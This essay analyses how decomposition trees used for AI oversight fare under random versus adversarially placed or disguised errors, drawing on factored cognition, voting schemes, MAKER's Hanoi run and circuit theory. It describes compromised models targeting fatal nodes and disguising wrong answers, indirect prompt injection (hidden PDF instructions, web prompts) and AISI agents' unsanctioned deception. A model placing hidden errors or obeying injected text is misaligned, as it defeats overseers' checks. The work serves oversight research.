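# Random and adversarially placed errors in decomposition trees

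## Decomposition trees and four assumptions about errors

A decomposition tree is a way of carrying out a large task by splitting it into smaller tasks, splitting those again where necessary, and combining the answers step by step into a single answer at the top. Long multiplication works like this, and so does an audit, though less neatly. The method matters for oversight in AI safety because a person who cannot judge a large piece of work as a whole may still be able to judge each of many small pieces of it.

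The non-profit Ought described one version in a May 2018 talk. A person receives a question and a scratchpad, and may reply at once or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to a different person, who sees only that question and the answers to any sub-questions of their own. Each person has a limit of, say, fifteen minutes, so nobody builds up a private understanding of the whole. This is called factored cognition, which Ought's later primer, *Factored Cognition*, defines in terms of "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought planned for machine-learning models to eventually replace the people, but warned that a model that acts when it should have abstained, even rarely, could set off a sequence of bad actions.

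Anyone who relies on a decomposition tree needs an estimate of how many wrong answers it can tolerate. The usual estimates treat wrong answers as accidents that can occur anywhere in the tree, but some are deliberate. If people judge an oversight scheme safe because its errors are rare, how far does that judgement still hold when someone or something has chosen the rare error?

### A tree of seven nodes

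Suppose a town publishes a report which concludes that a new bus lane shortened journeys along a busy road. A reader wants to know whether that conclusion follows from the report's sources, and splits the question like this:

- Root: does the conclusion follow? (Yes if both answers below are yes.)
  - Shorter: did journeys get shorter after the lane opened? (Yes if either answer below is yes.)
    - Logs: do the bus operator's logs show shorter journeys?
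    - Cameras: does the traffic-camera survey show shorter journeys?
  - Cause: do the sources rule out other causes? (Yes if both answers below are yes.)
    - Traffic: did the volume of traffic stay the same?
    - Roadworks: did the amount of roadworks stay the same?

Each line is a node, and the person or model that answers a node is its worker. If a node has others below it, its worker applies the combining rule shown in brackets to their answers. Workers can make mistakes in this step too. The answer at the top is the root answer.

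Suppose now that both the logs and the cameras show shorter journeys and traffic stayed the same, but a long stretch of roadworks ended in the week the lane opened. The correct answer at Roadworks is no, so the correct answers at Cause and the root are also no, which means the conclusion does not follow.

If the worker at Roadworks wrongly answers yes, the worker at Cause receives two yeses, applies the rule correctly and passes up a yes. The worker at Root does the same. The root answer is wrong even though six of the seven workers did their own step correctly. A node is fatal if a wrong answer there makes the root answer wrong even when every other worker does their own step correctly. A critical path is a chain of nodes along which a wrong answer travels to the top uncorrected. Here the critical path runs from Roadworks through Cause to Root, and all three nodes on it are fatal, since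 an error at Cause or Root would also make the root answer wrong.

A wrong no at Logs, by contrast, doesn't change the root answer, because Cameras still reports a yes and one yes is enough for Shorter. An error that leaves the root answer unchanged is called inconsequential. An error at Cameras is inconsequential for the same reason. An error at Traffic is too, because Cause comes out as no whatever Traffic reports. Even an error at Shorter is inconsequential, because the no from Cause already determines the root answer. The other three of the seven nodes are fatal, so the fatal fraction φ, the share of nodes that are fatal, is 3/7.

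The fatal fraction φ can differ between tasks that share the same tree. If the roadworks had continued unchanged, all four bottom answers would be yes, and a single wrong no at Traffic, Roadworks, Shorter, Cause or Root would change the result. The tree would then have φ = 5/7. An error at either Logs or Cameras alone would be harmless, but errors at both would flip Shorter and, as a result, Root. Identifying the fatal nodes in advance thus requires some idea of what the answers will be.

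### Four error models

The example took the wrong answer as given. An error model also describes what determines where the wrong answer occurs in the tree, what it contains and how it looks to a checker, which is a person or model that inspects a node's answer for errors. Below, "adversary" means whatever makes these choices, as is usual in proofs. It need not be a person or have a plan.

| Error | Location | Content | Appearance to a checker |
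|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Semi-random | Chance | An adversary, to do the most harm | Whatever the harmful content happens to look like |
| Placed | An adversary | An adversary | Whatever the harmful content happens to look like |
| Disguised | An adversary | An adversary | An adversary, to look correct or inconsequential |

A worker who misreads a date has made a random error. Estimates built on random errors usually also assume that errors at different nodes are independent, which can be false even without an adversary. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of ten research papers that each seem to show a new model is safe. If all ten rely on the same unnoticed assumption, they can all be wrong together, and anyone who combined them as ten separate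 pieces of evidence was badly overconfident. In the bus-lane tree, Logs and Cameras stop protecting against each other's errors if their workers misread tables in the same way, as two copies of one model might well do.

With yes-or-no answers, a semi-random error is no worse than a random one, because there is only one wrong answer to give. It can be worse when nodes return numbers or prose. If Logs reports a percentage, a slip might turn a 12% reduction into 11%, which changes nothing, while an adversary would turn it into an increase. Prose gives an adversary even more room, because the answer at one node becomes part of the next worker's input, and if that worker is a language model, the text may steer it as well as inform it. Ought gave this kind of risk as a reason to keep questions and answers short, since less bandwidth between nodes leaves fewer openings for an attack.

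An error at a randomly chosen node has a three in seven chance of hitting a fatal node. An adversary can hit one every time by choosing a node like Roadworks rather than Logs. To do so, the adversary has to know roughly which nodes are fatal and be able to reach one. Isolating the workers from each other withholds some of that knowledge, since a worker who sees only a question about roadworks does not see the rest of the tree. This may not help much, because a worker can often infer a question's purpose from its wording, and in practice one model may well answer every node. Worst-case analysis assumes the adversary has full knowledge, which may overstate the danger in any particular system.

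To disguise the error, the worker at Roadworks can answer yes and cite a genuine line from the previous year's edition of the town's register of works. A checker who looks up the line will find it. Alternatively, the worker can mention a small discrepancy in the dates and call it immaterial, so that the checker sees the error but lets it through. In both cases, a checker's success rate on ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to its success rate on deliberately hidden or downplayed errors.

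Learning theory has a precise version of the question of whether it matters who picks the location of errors if their number stays the same. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies algorithms that learn a rule from labelled examples when an adversary has corrupted some of them. Under malicious noise, each example is selected independently with probability η, and the adversary may replace the selected examples with anything. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole data set before picking which examples to corrupt, and the number of corruptions is drawn from the same distribution as under malicious noise. Malicious noise corresponds to semi-random errors and nasty noise to placed errors.

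Their results depend on whether the distribution of examples is fixed beforehand. If an algorithm must work for every distribution, the adversary gains little by choosing where the errors go, because anything efficiently learnable under malicious noise at rate η is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with roughly η more error. If the distribution is fixed, the gap between the two kinds of noise can be arbitrarily large. Assuming that one-way functions exist, which is standard in cryptography, for any constant r there is a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs of examples, the gap shrinks to a factor of two in the noise rate.

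These theorems are about learning from examples and do not carry over to trees. They are still evidence against any general rule, reassuring or alarming, about how much more harm errors do when an adversary chooses their locations, because that depends on the structure under attack.

### Three routes to a placed error

The most obvious route is a worker with aims of its own. A human worker might hold shares in the bus company. A model might acquire a goal other than giving correct answers, either in training or during the work. Such a worker is in a strong position because it knows its question and writes the answer. There is some recent evidence that models can deceive without being asked to. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in its cybersecurity tests had taken deceptive actions nobody had authorised. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber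 tests* (2026) quotes the institute's view that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, not all of them deceptive, in 10 of 122 runs, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*. The conditions were deliberately permissive, with some safety filters off, and AISI could not tell how far the agents took the scenario for fiction. The incident therefore shows that the behaviour occurs, but it is very little evidence of how often workers would deceive on an ordinary task.

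An honest worker can also go wrong because of a text it reads. Suppose the register of works contains an invisible instruction for any language model to report that nothing changed. Whoever wrote the line has never touched the tree, but knows which document contains it and therefore which question it will affect. This is called indirect prompt injection. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of systems of several language-model agents, distinguishes an outside adversary who controls content from one who controls a participating agent. The distinction is useful here because the remedies differ, and replacing a disloyal worker with a loyal one does nothing about a poisoned document. The survey also describes attacks in which every step looks valid and the violation shows only when someone traces the whole execution from the outside text to the final action.

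Peer review provides an unusually clear example. A conference decides on a paper by combining several reviews, which is a small decomposition tree with reviewers as workers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), written by organisers of the machine-learning conference ICML, explains how they caught reviewers who used language models after promising not to. In the PDF of every submission, they hid an instruction that a human reader would not see, telling a model to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. They caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. They put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged case.

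The instruction was harmless, but an author who wanted a kinder review could have hidden one in the same way, and it would have reached exactly the nodes that decide that author's paper. The figure of 795 also undercounts the reviews written with a model's help. As the organisers say, the method mainly catches people who paste a paper into a model and copy out the result, and it was public for most of the review period. In their tests shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time.

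Companies have tried the technique too. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 different hidden prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. The prompts try to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The count doesn't measure how many assistants obeyed.

Models can partly resist such text. In a public competition with 464 participants, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found all 13 models tested vulnerable, with between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeding. An attack generally counted only if it left no trace in the model's final reply to the user, so these are disguised errors in the sense of the table. The attackers could see the conversation beforehand and knew the exact action they had to trigger, so the organisers treat the rates as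 an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The remaining route involves no adversary. When a model is trained on human approval, reviewers mark down the mistakes they notice, and those mistakes become rarer. Mistakes that reviewers overlook earn the same approval as correct work, so training does not discourage them, and even encourages them if they make an answer more persuasive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the surviving errors will therefore cluster among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the model is not scheming. This selection produces the case in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, where the appearance of errors is fitted to the checker.

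The location of errors is less clear-cut here. Training of this kind pushes errors towards nodes that checkers judge badly, which need not be the fatal ones. But the two kinds of node largely coincide in the setting that worries Bowkis and colleagues, which is research on whether a new AI system is safe. The hardest steps to check in that research are deciding what an experiment really measures and weighing correlated results against each other, and the final verdict depends on those steps. This argument is based on how training works; the experiments that bear on it come later.

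A low measured error rate does not rule out any of these problems. A worker with its own aims can answer a thousand routine questions correctly and give a wrong answer only on the one question that affects those aims. A poisoned document corrupts only the nodes that read it, and a random sample of past tasks may include none of them. Errors that training has fitted to the reviewers distort the measurement even more, because the same reviewers who miss these errors compile the error rate.

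## One tree calculated under random and placed errors

People turn a measured error rate into an estimate for a whole tree with a short calculation. Suppose that a tree has n nodes, that a share φ of them is fatal, and that each worker answers wrongly with probability p, independently of the others. The tree then has φn fatal nodes. The root answer is right if the workers at all of those nodes are right, and the probability of that is 1 − p multiplied by itself φn times. So:

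root failure = 1 − (1 − p)^(φn)

When the probability of a wrong root answer is small, it is close to pφn, the expected number of wrong answers at fatal nodes. In the bus-lane tree, which has three fatal nodes, workers who err 1% of the time produce a wrong root answer about 3% of the time.

Anyone who uses the formula assumes that:

- every node has the same error rate, so a rate measured across the tree also holds at its fatal nodes;
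- errors at different nodes are independent;
- inconsequential errors stay inconsequential in combination, and no error repairs another;
- φ is known and does not change from task to task;
- the error rate on the real task equals the rate in testing.

When errors are independent, ignoring combinations often makes little difference. In the version of the bus-lane tree with five fatal nodes, the root fails 4.9% of the time at a p of 1%, and a joint error at Logs and Cameras adds only about 0.01 percentage points. But if the workers at Logs and Cameras always err together, the pair adds almost a full point.

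The assumption of a uniform error rate fails in a different way. An adversary who chooses where errors occur can keep the average error rate across the tree arbitrarily low while making the rate at one fatal node 100%.

### A thousand nodes, twenty of them fatal

Suppose a tree has 1,000 nodes, of which 20 are fatal, so φ is 2%. Each worker errs once in 2,000 answers, so p = 0.05%. Under random errors, the root fails with probability 1 − 0.9995²⁰, or about 1%. Combinations of errors at the other 980 nodes could raise this a little. Those nodes form about 480,000 pairs, and if 1% of them were jointly fatal, they would add roughly 0.1 percentage points.

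Now suppose that honest workers never err, but each of the 1,000 workers has a 0.05% chance of being compromised. A compromised worker gives whichever wrong answer does the most harm. If the tree's operator assigns workers to nodes at random, these are semi-random errors, and the arithmetic is the same as before. A compromised worker does damage only if it is assigned to one of the 20 fatal nodes, so the chance that the root fails is still about 1%.

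If workers instead choose their tasks from an open list, and a compromised worker can recognise a fatal node, then one compromised worker anywhere among the 1,000 is enough to make the tree fail. The probability of having at least one is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. The expected number of compromised workers per tree is 0.5 in both cases, which differ only in whether those workers can choose their node.

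To get back to 1%, whoever runs the tree needs a lower rate of compromise, q, such that (1 − q)^n equals (1 − p)^(φn). For small rates this means q ≈ φp. Here that is 0.001%, one worker in 100,000, which is 50 times lower than before. The factor of 50 is 1/φ. (The failure probability itself rises only about fortyfold, because a probability can't keep growing in proportion as it approaches 100%.)

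The two estimates differ by the factor 1/φ, so the gap between them is widest in the trees that look safest by the usual formula. If a designer adds redundancy that halves the number of fatal nodes from 20 to 10, the probability of root failure under random errors also halves, from 1% to 0.5%. Under placed errors it stays at 39%, because a compromised worker needs only one fatal node. In the small bus-lane tree, where φ = 3/7, the factor is only 7/3.

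Compromised workers can do considerable damage even with only partial choice over their tasks. Suppose each one sees ten randomly drawn tasks and takes a fatal one if any is available. Each then has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of reaching a fatal node, and the root fails with a probability of nearly 9%. A rule that lets workers decline tasks they find unclear could unintentionally have this effect.

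All of this assumed 1,000 separate workers. If one model answers every node instead, let c be the probability that this model is compromised, and suppose that a compromised model always corrupts at least one fatal node. Then:

root failure = c + (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^(φn)]

The first term does not contain p. A compromised model that answers 999 nodes correctly and one fatal node wrongly has a node accuracy of 99.9%, but its root answer is always wrong. An honest model with the same accuracy gets the root answer wrong about 2% of the time. Better training can reduce the second term to zero, which leaves a root failure rate of c.

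If c is 0.05%, the chance that compromise makes the root fail is 0.05% with a single model and 39% with 1,000 independent workers who can each reach any node. But an employer with thousands of workers can estimate the rate of compromise from the ones who get caught. A single model provides no such count, so c has to be estimated from evidence about that model's aims and exposure to attack.

### Majority of three

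The 1,000-node tree has no protection against errors at its fatal nodes. The obvious remedy is to ask three workers and take the majority answer, then take the majority of three such answers.

Suppose 3¹⁰ = 59,049 workers each answer the same yes-or-no question. These workers are the leaves, or bottom nodes, of a tree. Each node above them takes the majority of three answers from the layer below, and after ten layers a single answer remains at the root. If each answer is independently wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong when all three answers are wrong, with probability p³, or when exactly two are, with probability 3p²(1 − p). The sum is 3p² − 2p³, which is smaller than p for any p below one half, so errors become rarer with every layer. A 10% error rate falls to 2.8% after one layer and to 0.23% after two.

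An adversary has to flip two of the root's three children, two of the three children of each of those, and so on down to the leaves. That takes two errors in a one-layer tree, four in a two-layer tree and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in a ten-layer tree.

| Layers | Leaves | Root failure when 10% of leaves err at random | Placed leaf errors that always flip the root | Their share of all leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
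| 1 | 3 | 2.8% | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.23% | 4 | 44% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.0016% | 8 | 30% |
| 5 | 243 | about 2 in 10¹⁸ | 32 | 13% |
| 10 | 59,049 | less than 1 in 10⁵⁵³ | 1,024 | 1.7% |

With ten layers, about 5,900 random wrong answers almost never flip the root, while 1,024 well-placed ones always do. Adding layers makes the tree more resistant to random errors, but it also reduces the share of leaves an adversary needs. That share is (2/3)^h for h layers, which tends to zero as h grows and is 0.03% at 20 layers.

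An algorithm must also read at least 2^h leaves of such a tree to be certain of the root's value, as Magniez, Nayak and colleagues (2013) note in *Improved bounds for the randomized decision tree complexity of recursive majority*. The reason is the same, since a set of leaves determines the root only if it determines two of the three children at every level.

Some of this weakness comes from the layers rather than from voting itself. If all 59,049 workers voted in one flat ballot, an adversary would need 29,525 wrong votes, about 29 times as many as in the tree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a smaller case, with nine workers in three groups of three, each group with a lead who reports to a supervisor. If each lead reports only the group's majority, four wrong votes can win if two fall in one group and two in another. Of the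 126 ways to spread four wrong votes over nine workers, 27 do this, so four randomly placed wrong votes win 21% of the time, while an adversary can always place them to win. If each lead instead reports how many of the three voted yes, the supervisor can add up the counts and recover the flat verdict, which takes five wrong votes to overturn. This requires one extra bit per message and honest leads.

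The combining steps may also make errors, which the table does not account for. The ten-layer tree has 29,524 combining steps above its leaves. An adversary can make the root answer wrong by corrupting only the combining step at the root, two steps one layer down, or four steps in the layer below that. The figure of 1,024 applies only to an adversary who can corrupt only leaves. Even random errors in the combining steps invalidate the tiny probabilities in the table. If each combining step errs 0.05% of the time, the root answer is wrong at least about 0.05% of the time, however many layers lie below it. Computer scientists have long studied how reliable a circuit can be when its gates are faulty, and separate limits apply when the faults are adversarial.

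The table also assumes that every leaf has the same correct answer, and its low error rates depend on this as much as on taking majorities. The assumption fits 59,049 attempts at one question, but in most decomposition trees the leaves hold different questions, so the correct answers are a mixture of yes and no. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm (2000), in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation*, consider the same tree when the correct answers are independent coin flips. A small error rate then grows by a factor of 3/2 with each layer, because each of a node's three children decides the majority half the time, when the other two disagree. An error rate of 0.1% at the leaves becomes about 5% at the root after ten layers. Starting from 10%, the root is wrong about 45% of the time, almost as often as a coin toss would be.

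Mixed answers help an adversary even more. Magniez and colleagues define a set of hard inputs in which every node above the leaves has exactly one child that disagrees with it. On these inputs, the majority at every node depends on both agreeing children, so corrupting any one of 1,024 leaves flips the root. An adversary who knows the correct answers can identify these leaves and needs to corrupt only one.

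### Unfair players and coin flips

Voting researchers have long studied the gap between random and placed votes. Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, asked how a group can toss a fair coin when some of its members cheat. In the simplest scheme, every member announces a random bit and a fixed rule turns the bits into one result. A cheating member waits to see the honest members' bits, then picks whichever bit helps. Ben-Or and Linial found schemes "significantly more robust than majority voting".

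*Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model* (Dodis, 2006) includes worst-case placement in its definition of success. A central adversary chooses which players to corrupt before the game begins and coordinates everything they do. A scheme tolerates b cheats only if it withstands every possible group of b players, not just a typical one.

Benjamini and colleagues credit Ben-Or and Linial with the notion of influence. A player's influence is the probability that changing that player's bit changes the result when all the players' bits are random. In a decomposition tree, this is the probability that a given leaf is fatal when the correct answers are coin flips. Ben-Or and Linial calculated that every leaf of the majority-of-three tree has an influence of about 1/2^h. With ten layers that is 1/1,024, so on average about 58 of the 59,049 leaves are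 fatal, and φ among the leaves is about 0.1%.

In the coin-flipping game, the tree resists cheating better than a flat vote. A flat vote among 59,049 honest coin-flippers typically ends with a margin of about 243, the square root of the number of players. A group of 243 cheats can therefore decide the result about two times in three. In the tree, k cheating leaves can decide the result with probability at most k/1,024, so 243 cheats succeed less than one time in four.

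This result differs from the earlier comparison, in which an adversary needed 29 times as many errors to overturn a flat vote as to overturn the tree, because the honest voters behave differently. Workers who mostly know the answer give a flat vote a margin of tens of thousands, and grouping them into threes loses most of it, whereas voters who flip coins have hardly any margin to lose. A designer who chooses the majority-of-three tree because theorists call it robust should first consider how often honest workers will agree.

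Later results limit every rule for combining votes, again assuming that honest players flip coins. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (2026) proves that for any rule with a yes-or-no result, some coalition of order n/√(log n) players can force one of the two results almost every time, even if each vote can take many values. The share of players in such a coalition shrinks toward zero as n grows. The theorem applies where honest answers look like coin flips, as they might on a question that workers find very hard. It does not carry over to workers who know the answer, because no minority can change the result of a flat majority vote when the honest workers all agree.

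### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) is the best demonstration that a long decomposition can survive frequent small errors. In it, a language model solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier attempts with a single model had gone wrong after at most a few hundred moves.

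Their system, MAKER, makes each move a separate task. A fresh call to OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, and both go to the next call. The decomposition tree is an extreme case, because all of its more than a million nodes lie on the critical path. An error at any node is fatal, so φ = 1. With an error rate of one in a thousand and no correction, the chance of a perfect run is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ by the usual formula.

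MAKER corrects errors by voting at each step. It keeps drawing answers from the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. The rule resembles a gambler's game in which one player must get k coins ahead. If the correct answer competes with a single wrong answer that has probability p on each draw, the vote goes wrong with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.1% and k = 3, this is about one in a billion per step, or about 0.1% for the whole puzzle. With k = 2, the whole puzzle would fail about 65% of the time. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical at this length. Meyerson and colleagues chose k = 3 after measuring error rates on a random sample of steps, and the full run contained no wrong move.

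MAKER also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) or in the wrong format before it can count as a vote. The error rate was around 0.1% for short responses but rose to about 10% beyond roughly 700 tokens. The main benefit of discarding these responses, though, was to reduce the number of steps at which both of the first two votes were wrong. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, Meyerson and colleagues should have found one or two such steps at most. They found many more under lenient rules for length and format, and the strict rules removed some of them.

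The errors were close to random, but not completely. In a preliminary test on 10,000 steps, two separate runs never both erred at the same step. But in the full run, step 10,241 needed 18 votes, for no apparent reason, before the correct answer was far enough ahead. Part of the reason may be that, in the sample responses Meyerson and colleagues print, two wrong answers competed with the correct one. Both came from the same mistake: the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. The two answers described the resulting pile differently, so their votes were counted separately.

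A split like this can greatly affect the result of a vote. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) considers a case where a model answers a question 16 times and the most common answer wins. Each response has a 30% chance of being correct, a 60% chance of being wrong and a 10% chance of being an abstention. The correct answer wins only 7.4% of the time if all the wrong responses agree, but 88.7% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 different wrong answers. Random errors tend to be spread out, whereas an adversary would make all the wrong votes agree. The voting rule here is simpler than MAKER's, but the same point applies to both.

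Placed errors break this assumption in MAKER first. A wrong result at any step ruins the solution, so an adversary gains nothing by choosing which step to attack, but does gain by putting several wrong votes on the same step. The run needed at least three votes at each of its 1,048,575 steps, more than 3.1 million in all, and an error rate of one in a thousand would make about 3,100 of them wrong. If those wrong votes are scattered at random, they almost certainly do no harm. But if the first three votes at a single step are wrong and identical, they decide that step, and the solution is wrong from there on.

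*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* gives a simple way to quantify such agreement. With probability q, a shared failure raises the error rate of all the workers at once. If nine workers vote in one flat ballot and each independently errs 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.09% of the time. Adding a 1% chance of a shared failure in which all nine give the wrong answer raises this to about 1.1%. More voters would reduce the 0.09% from independent errors but not the 1% from shared failures.

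The calibration would also fail, because a random sample of 10,000 steps has about a 1% chance of including any particular step. A model that errs at just one position would most likely pass with a very low measured error rate. Discarding long and badly formatted responses wouldn't help either, because those are signs of confusion, and a deliberate wrong answer can be short and well formatted.

Meyerson and colleagues see extreme decomposition as a protection against deliberate harm. Each agent has a narrow task and is given little information about the world, and running several agents independently on each step "substantially reduces the ability of agents to collude". That is plausible for different models that would need to exchange messages to coordinate. In the experiment, however, every agent was the same model. Each agent was also given the exact position of the disks, which identifies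 the step because no position occurs twice in the shortest solution. A model disposed to answer wrongly at one position would therefore do so in nearly every vote on that step, without any communication between agents. Meyerson and colleagues recommend using a greater variety of models to make accidental errors less correlated. This would also help against deliberate errors, if the models do not share the same flaw or read the same poisoned text.

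Towers of Hanoi is also an unusually favorable task, because the prompt contained the strategy, each step had one correct answer, and a simple program could have checked it. Meyerson and colleagues tried a more general version on multiplication, in which agents also vote on how to split a problem and how to combine the results. It solved every product of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of the six-digit products. For random errors, voting on the combining steps removes the reliance on a single fallible step at the root. But gpt-4.1-mini again filled every role, so one compromised model could have swung the vote at the root as easily as at a leaf.

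*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a later theory of agent networks, treats MAKER's success as support for its design principles, because MAKER splits its task finely and has the parts verify each other, as the theory recommends. This support is limited to the failures the theory counts, which are erasures, or missing answers. The theory leaves out debates between language models, because messages there can be persuasive and "confidently wrong". Unlike a missing answer, a placed error does not show the next worker where the problem is.

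## Theorems on circuits and trees with adversarial faults

Computer scientists have studied networks with unreliable parts since the 1950s, mostly Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes yes-or-no inputs and produces a yes-or-no output. An AND gate outputs yes if all its inputs are yes, and an OR gate outputs yes if at least one is. The bus-lane tree is a small Boolean circuit in which Root and Cause are AND gates, Shorter is an OR gate, and the four bottom answers are the inputs. Theorems about faulty gates therefore apply to faulty combining steps.

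### Gates that fail at random

Von Neumann (1952) set out the standard model, in which each gate fails independently with a small probability p, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956. He regarded error as "an essential part of the process" and looked for ways to build reliable machines from such gates.

Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues give a short proof in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* that redundancy solves this problem. The circuit carries many copies of every intermediate answer and performs each step separately on every copy. It then divides the copies into groups of three and replaces each group with its majority. A copy enters a step wrong with probability at most p. With two-input gates, and allowing for fresh noise before and after the gate, it comes out wrong with probability at most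 5p. The majority of three is then wrong with probability at most 3(5p)² + (5p)³. If p is below about 1.3%, that is less than p, so the copies are as accurate at the end of the step as at the beginning, but only a third as many remain. A circuit with d steps therefore has to start with 3^d copies of each value, so its size grows exponentially with the number of steps. For ordinary circuits, other constructions increase the size only polynomially.

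The proof requires faults in different copies to be independent, but it assumes nothing about what a faulty gate outputs. It therefore still works if chance decides which gates fail and an adversary then controls those gates. Aharonov and colleagues note that most positive results in the field hold for such an adversary. These circuits withstand what the earlier table calls semi-random errors.

A formula is a circuit in which each gate passes its output to only one other gate, so the circuit is shaped like a tree. Evans and Pippenger, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, put the upper limit on p at about 8.9% for formulas made of two-input NAND gates, which are AND gates with the output reversed. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for gates with any odd number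 of inputs.

Redundancy cannot protect the last gate, because no later gate can correct its errors. Haeupler and Resch (2018), in *Coding for Interactive Communication with Small Memory and Applications to Robust Circuits*, state that no circuit in von Neumann's model can therefore guarantee the right output with a probability above 1 − p. If a circuit has 100 outputs and p is 1%, all of them are right only about 37% of the time. When faults are random, an engineer can compensate by making the final gates more reliable. *The Power of Heterogeneity in Near-Threshold*, a work on low-voltage chips, notes that gates far from the output can be less reliable if there is enough redundancy.

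An adversary who controls a single fault can place it at the output gate and make any circuit give the wrong answer. Theorists therefore had to limit what a faulty gate can do before they could prove positive results about adversarially placed faults.

### Short-circuit faults

Kleitman, Leighton and Ma (1997) proposed such a limit in *On the Design of Reliable Boolean Circuits That Contain Partially Unreliable Gates*. A gate with a short-circuit fault outputs one of its inputs, chosen by an adversary who may know the whole circuit and the inputs. But if a gate's inputs are all yes or all no, even a faulty gate has to output that value.

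A short-circuit fault models a worker who can choose which of the received answers to pass on but cannot make one up. In the bus-lane tree, such a worker at Cause can pass on Traffic's yes and ignore Roadworks' no, which makes the root answer wrong. If Traffic and Roadworks had both reported no, the worker could not have reported yes.

To withstand any e faults, Kleitman and colleagues run several copies of the circuit, with the number proportional to e, so that most copies contain no fault. They then take the majority of the copies' outputs, using a circuit that is itself built to survive short-circuits. If the original circuit has |C| gates, the total size is at most of order e·|C| + e^1.585. Ignoring constant factors, protecting 1,000 gates against ten faults takes about 10,000 gates.

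They also proved that a circuit that withstands k faults needs at least on the order of k log k / log log k gates, even to compute something as simple as the AND of two values. This lower bound holds however powerful the individual gates are. Because it grows faster than k, the share of faulty gates that a circuit can withstand shrinks towards zero as the circuit grows.

This makes it seem hard to tolerate faults in, say, 5% of gates. *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Kalai, Lewko and Rao, 2012) gets around the problem by counting faults along each path from an input to the output instead of across the whole circuit. Its simplest example is the AND of two values, which Cause can illustrate.

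Sixty-three workers in six layers replace the one worker at Cause. Each takes the AND of two answers from the layer below, and the bottom layer takes its answers from 64 slots. The path from the top worker to a slot makes six turns, each left or right. If most of them are left, the slot holds a copy of Traffic's answer; otherwise it holds a copy of Roadworks' answer. This arrangement withstands two short-circuits on every path.

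To see why, suppose Traffic's answer is no and Roadworks' answer is yes, so the correct output is no. Consider the route down from the top that goes left at every healthy gate and, at every faulty gate, follows whichever input the adversary has connected. This route meets at most two faulty gates, so at least four of its six turns are to the left, and it ends at a copy of Traffic's no. On the way back up, a healthy AND gate that receives a no outputs no, and a faulty gate on the route copies the no it receives. The no therefore reaches the top. If Roadworks' answer is no instead, the same argument works with right turns.

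All 48 workers in the bottom two layers (76% of the total) can be faulty without changing the output, since that puts only two faults on each path. But if Traffic says yes and Roadworks says no, four faulty workers (6%) can decide the output when they occupy the top four positions on the far left. Each passes on the answer from its left, so the output comes from a part of the tree that contains only copies of Traffic's yes.

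The adversary's budget has to apply to each path. An adversary who controls every gate on one path can pass the value at the bottom of that path straight to the output. In a deep tree, one path contains a tiny share of the gates (20 out of about a million in a binary tree with 20 layers), so limiting the faulty share of all gates would give no useful guarantee.

Formulas that mix AND and OR gates need a more elaborate construction. Kalai and colleagues use Karchmer and Wigderson's correspondence between a formula and a conversation. Alice holds a set of input values for which the formula outputs no, and Omar holds a set for which it outputs yes. To find an input on which their values differ, they walk down from the output gate. At an AND gate, Alice names a branch that outputs no on her values. At an OR gate, Omar names one that outputs yes on his. A short-circuit fault corresponds to an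 adversary overwriting the message sent at that gate, so a conversation that tolerates overwritten messages can be turned back into a formula that tolerates faulty gates.

When the players notice they have taken a wrong branch, they back up two steps. An overwritten message sets them back by at most two units of progress and a correct one advances them by at least one, so they reach the end if fewer than a third of the messages are overwritten. The resulting formula withstands faults at just under a sixth of the gates on every path. It needs three-input gates; with two-input gates, the fraction is a tenth.

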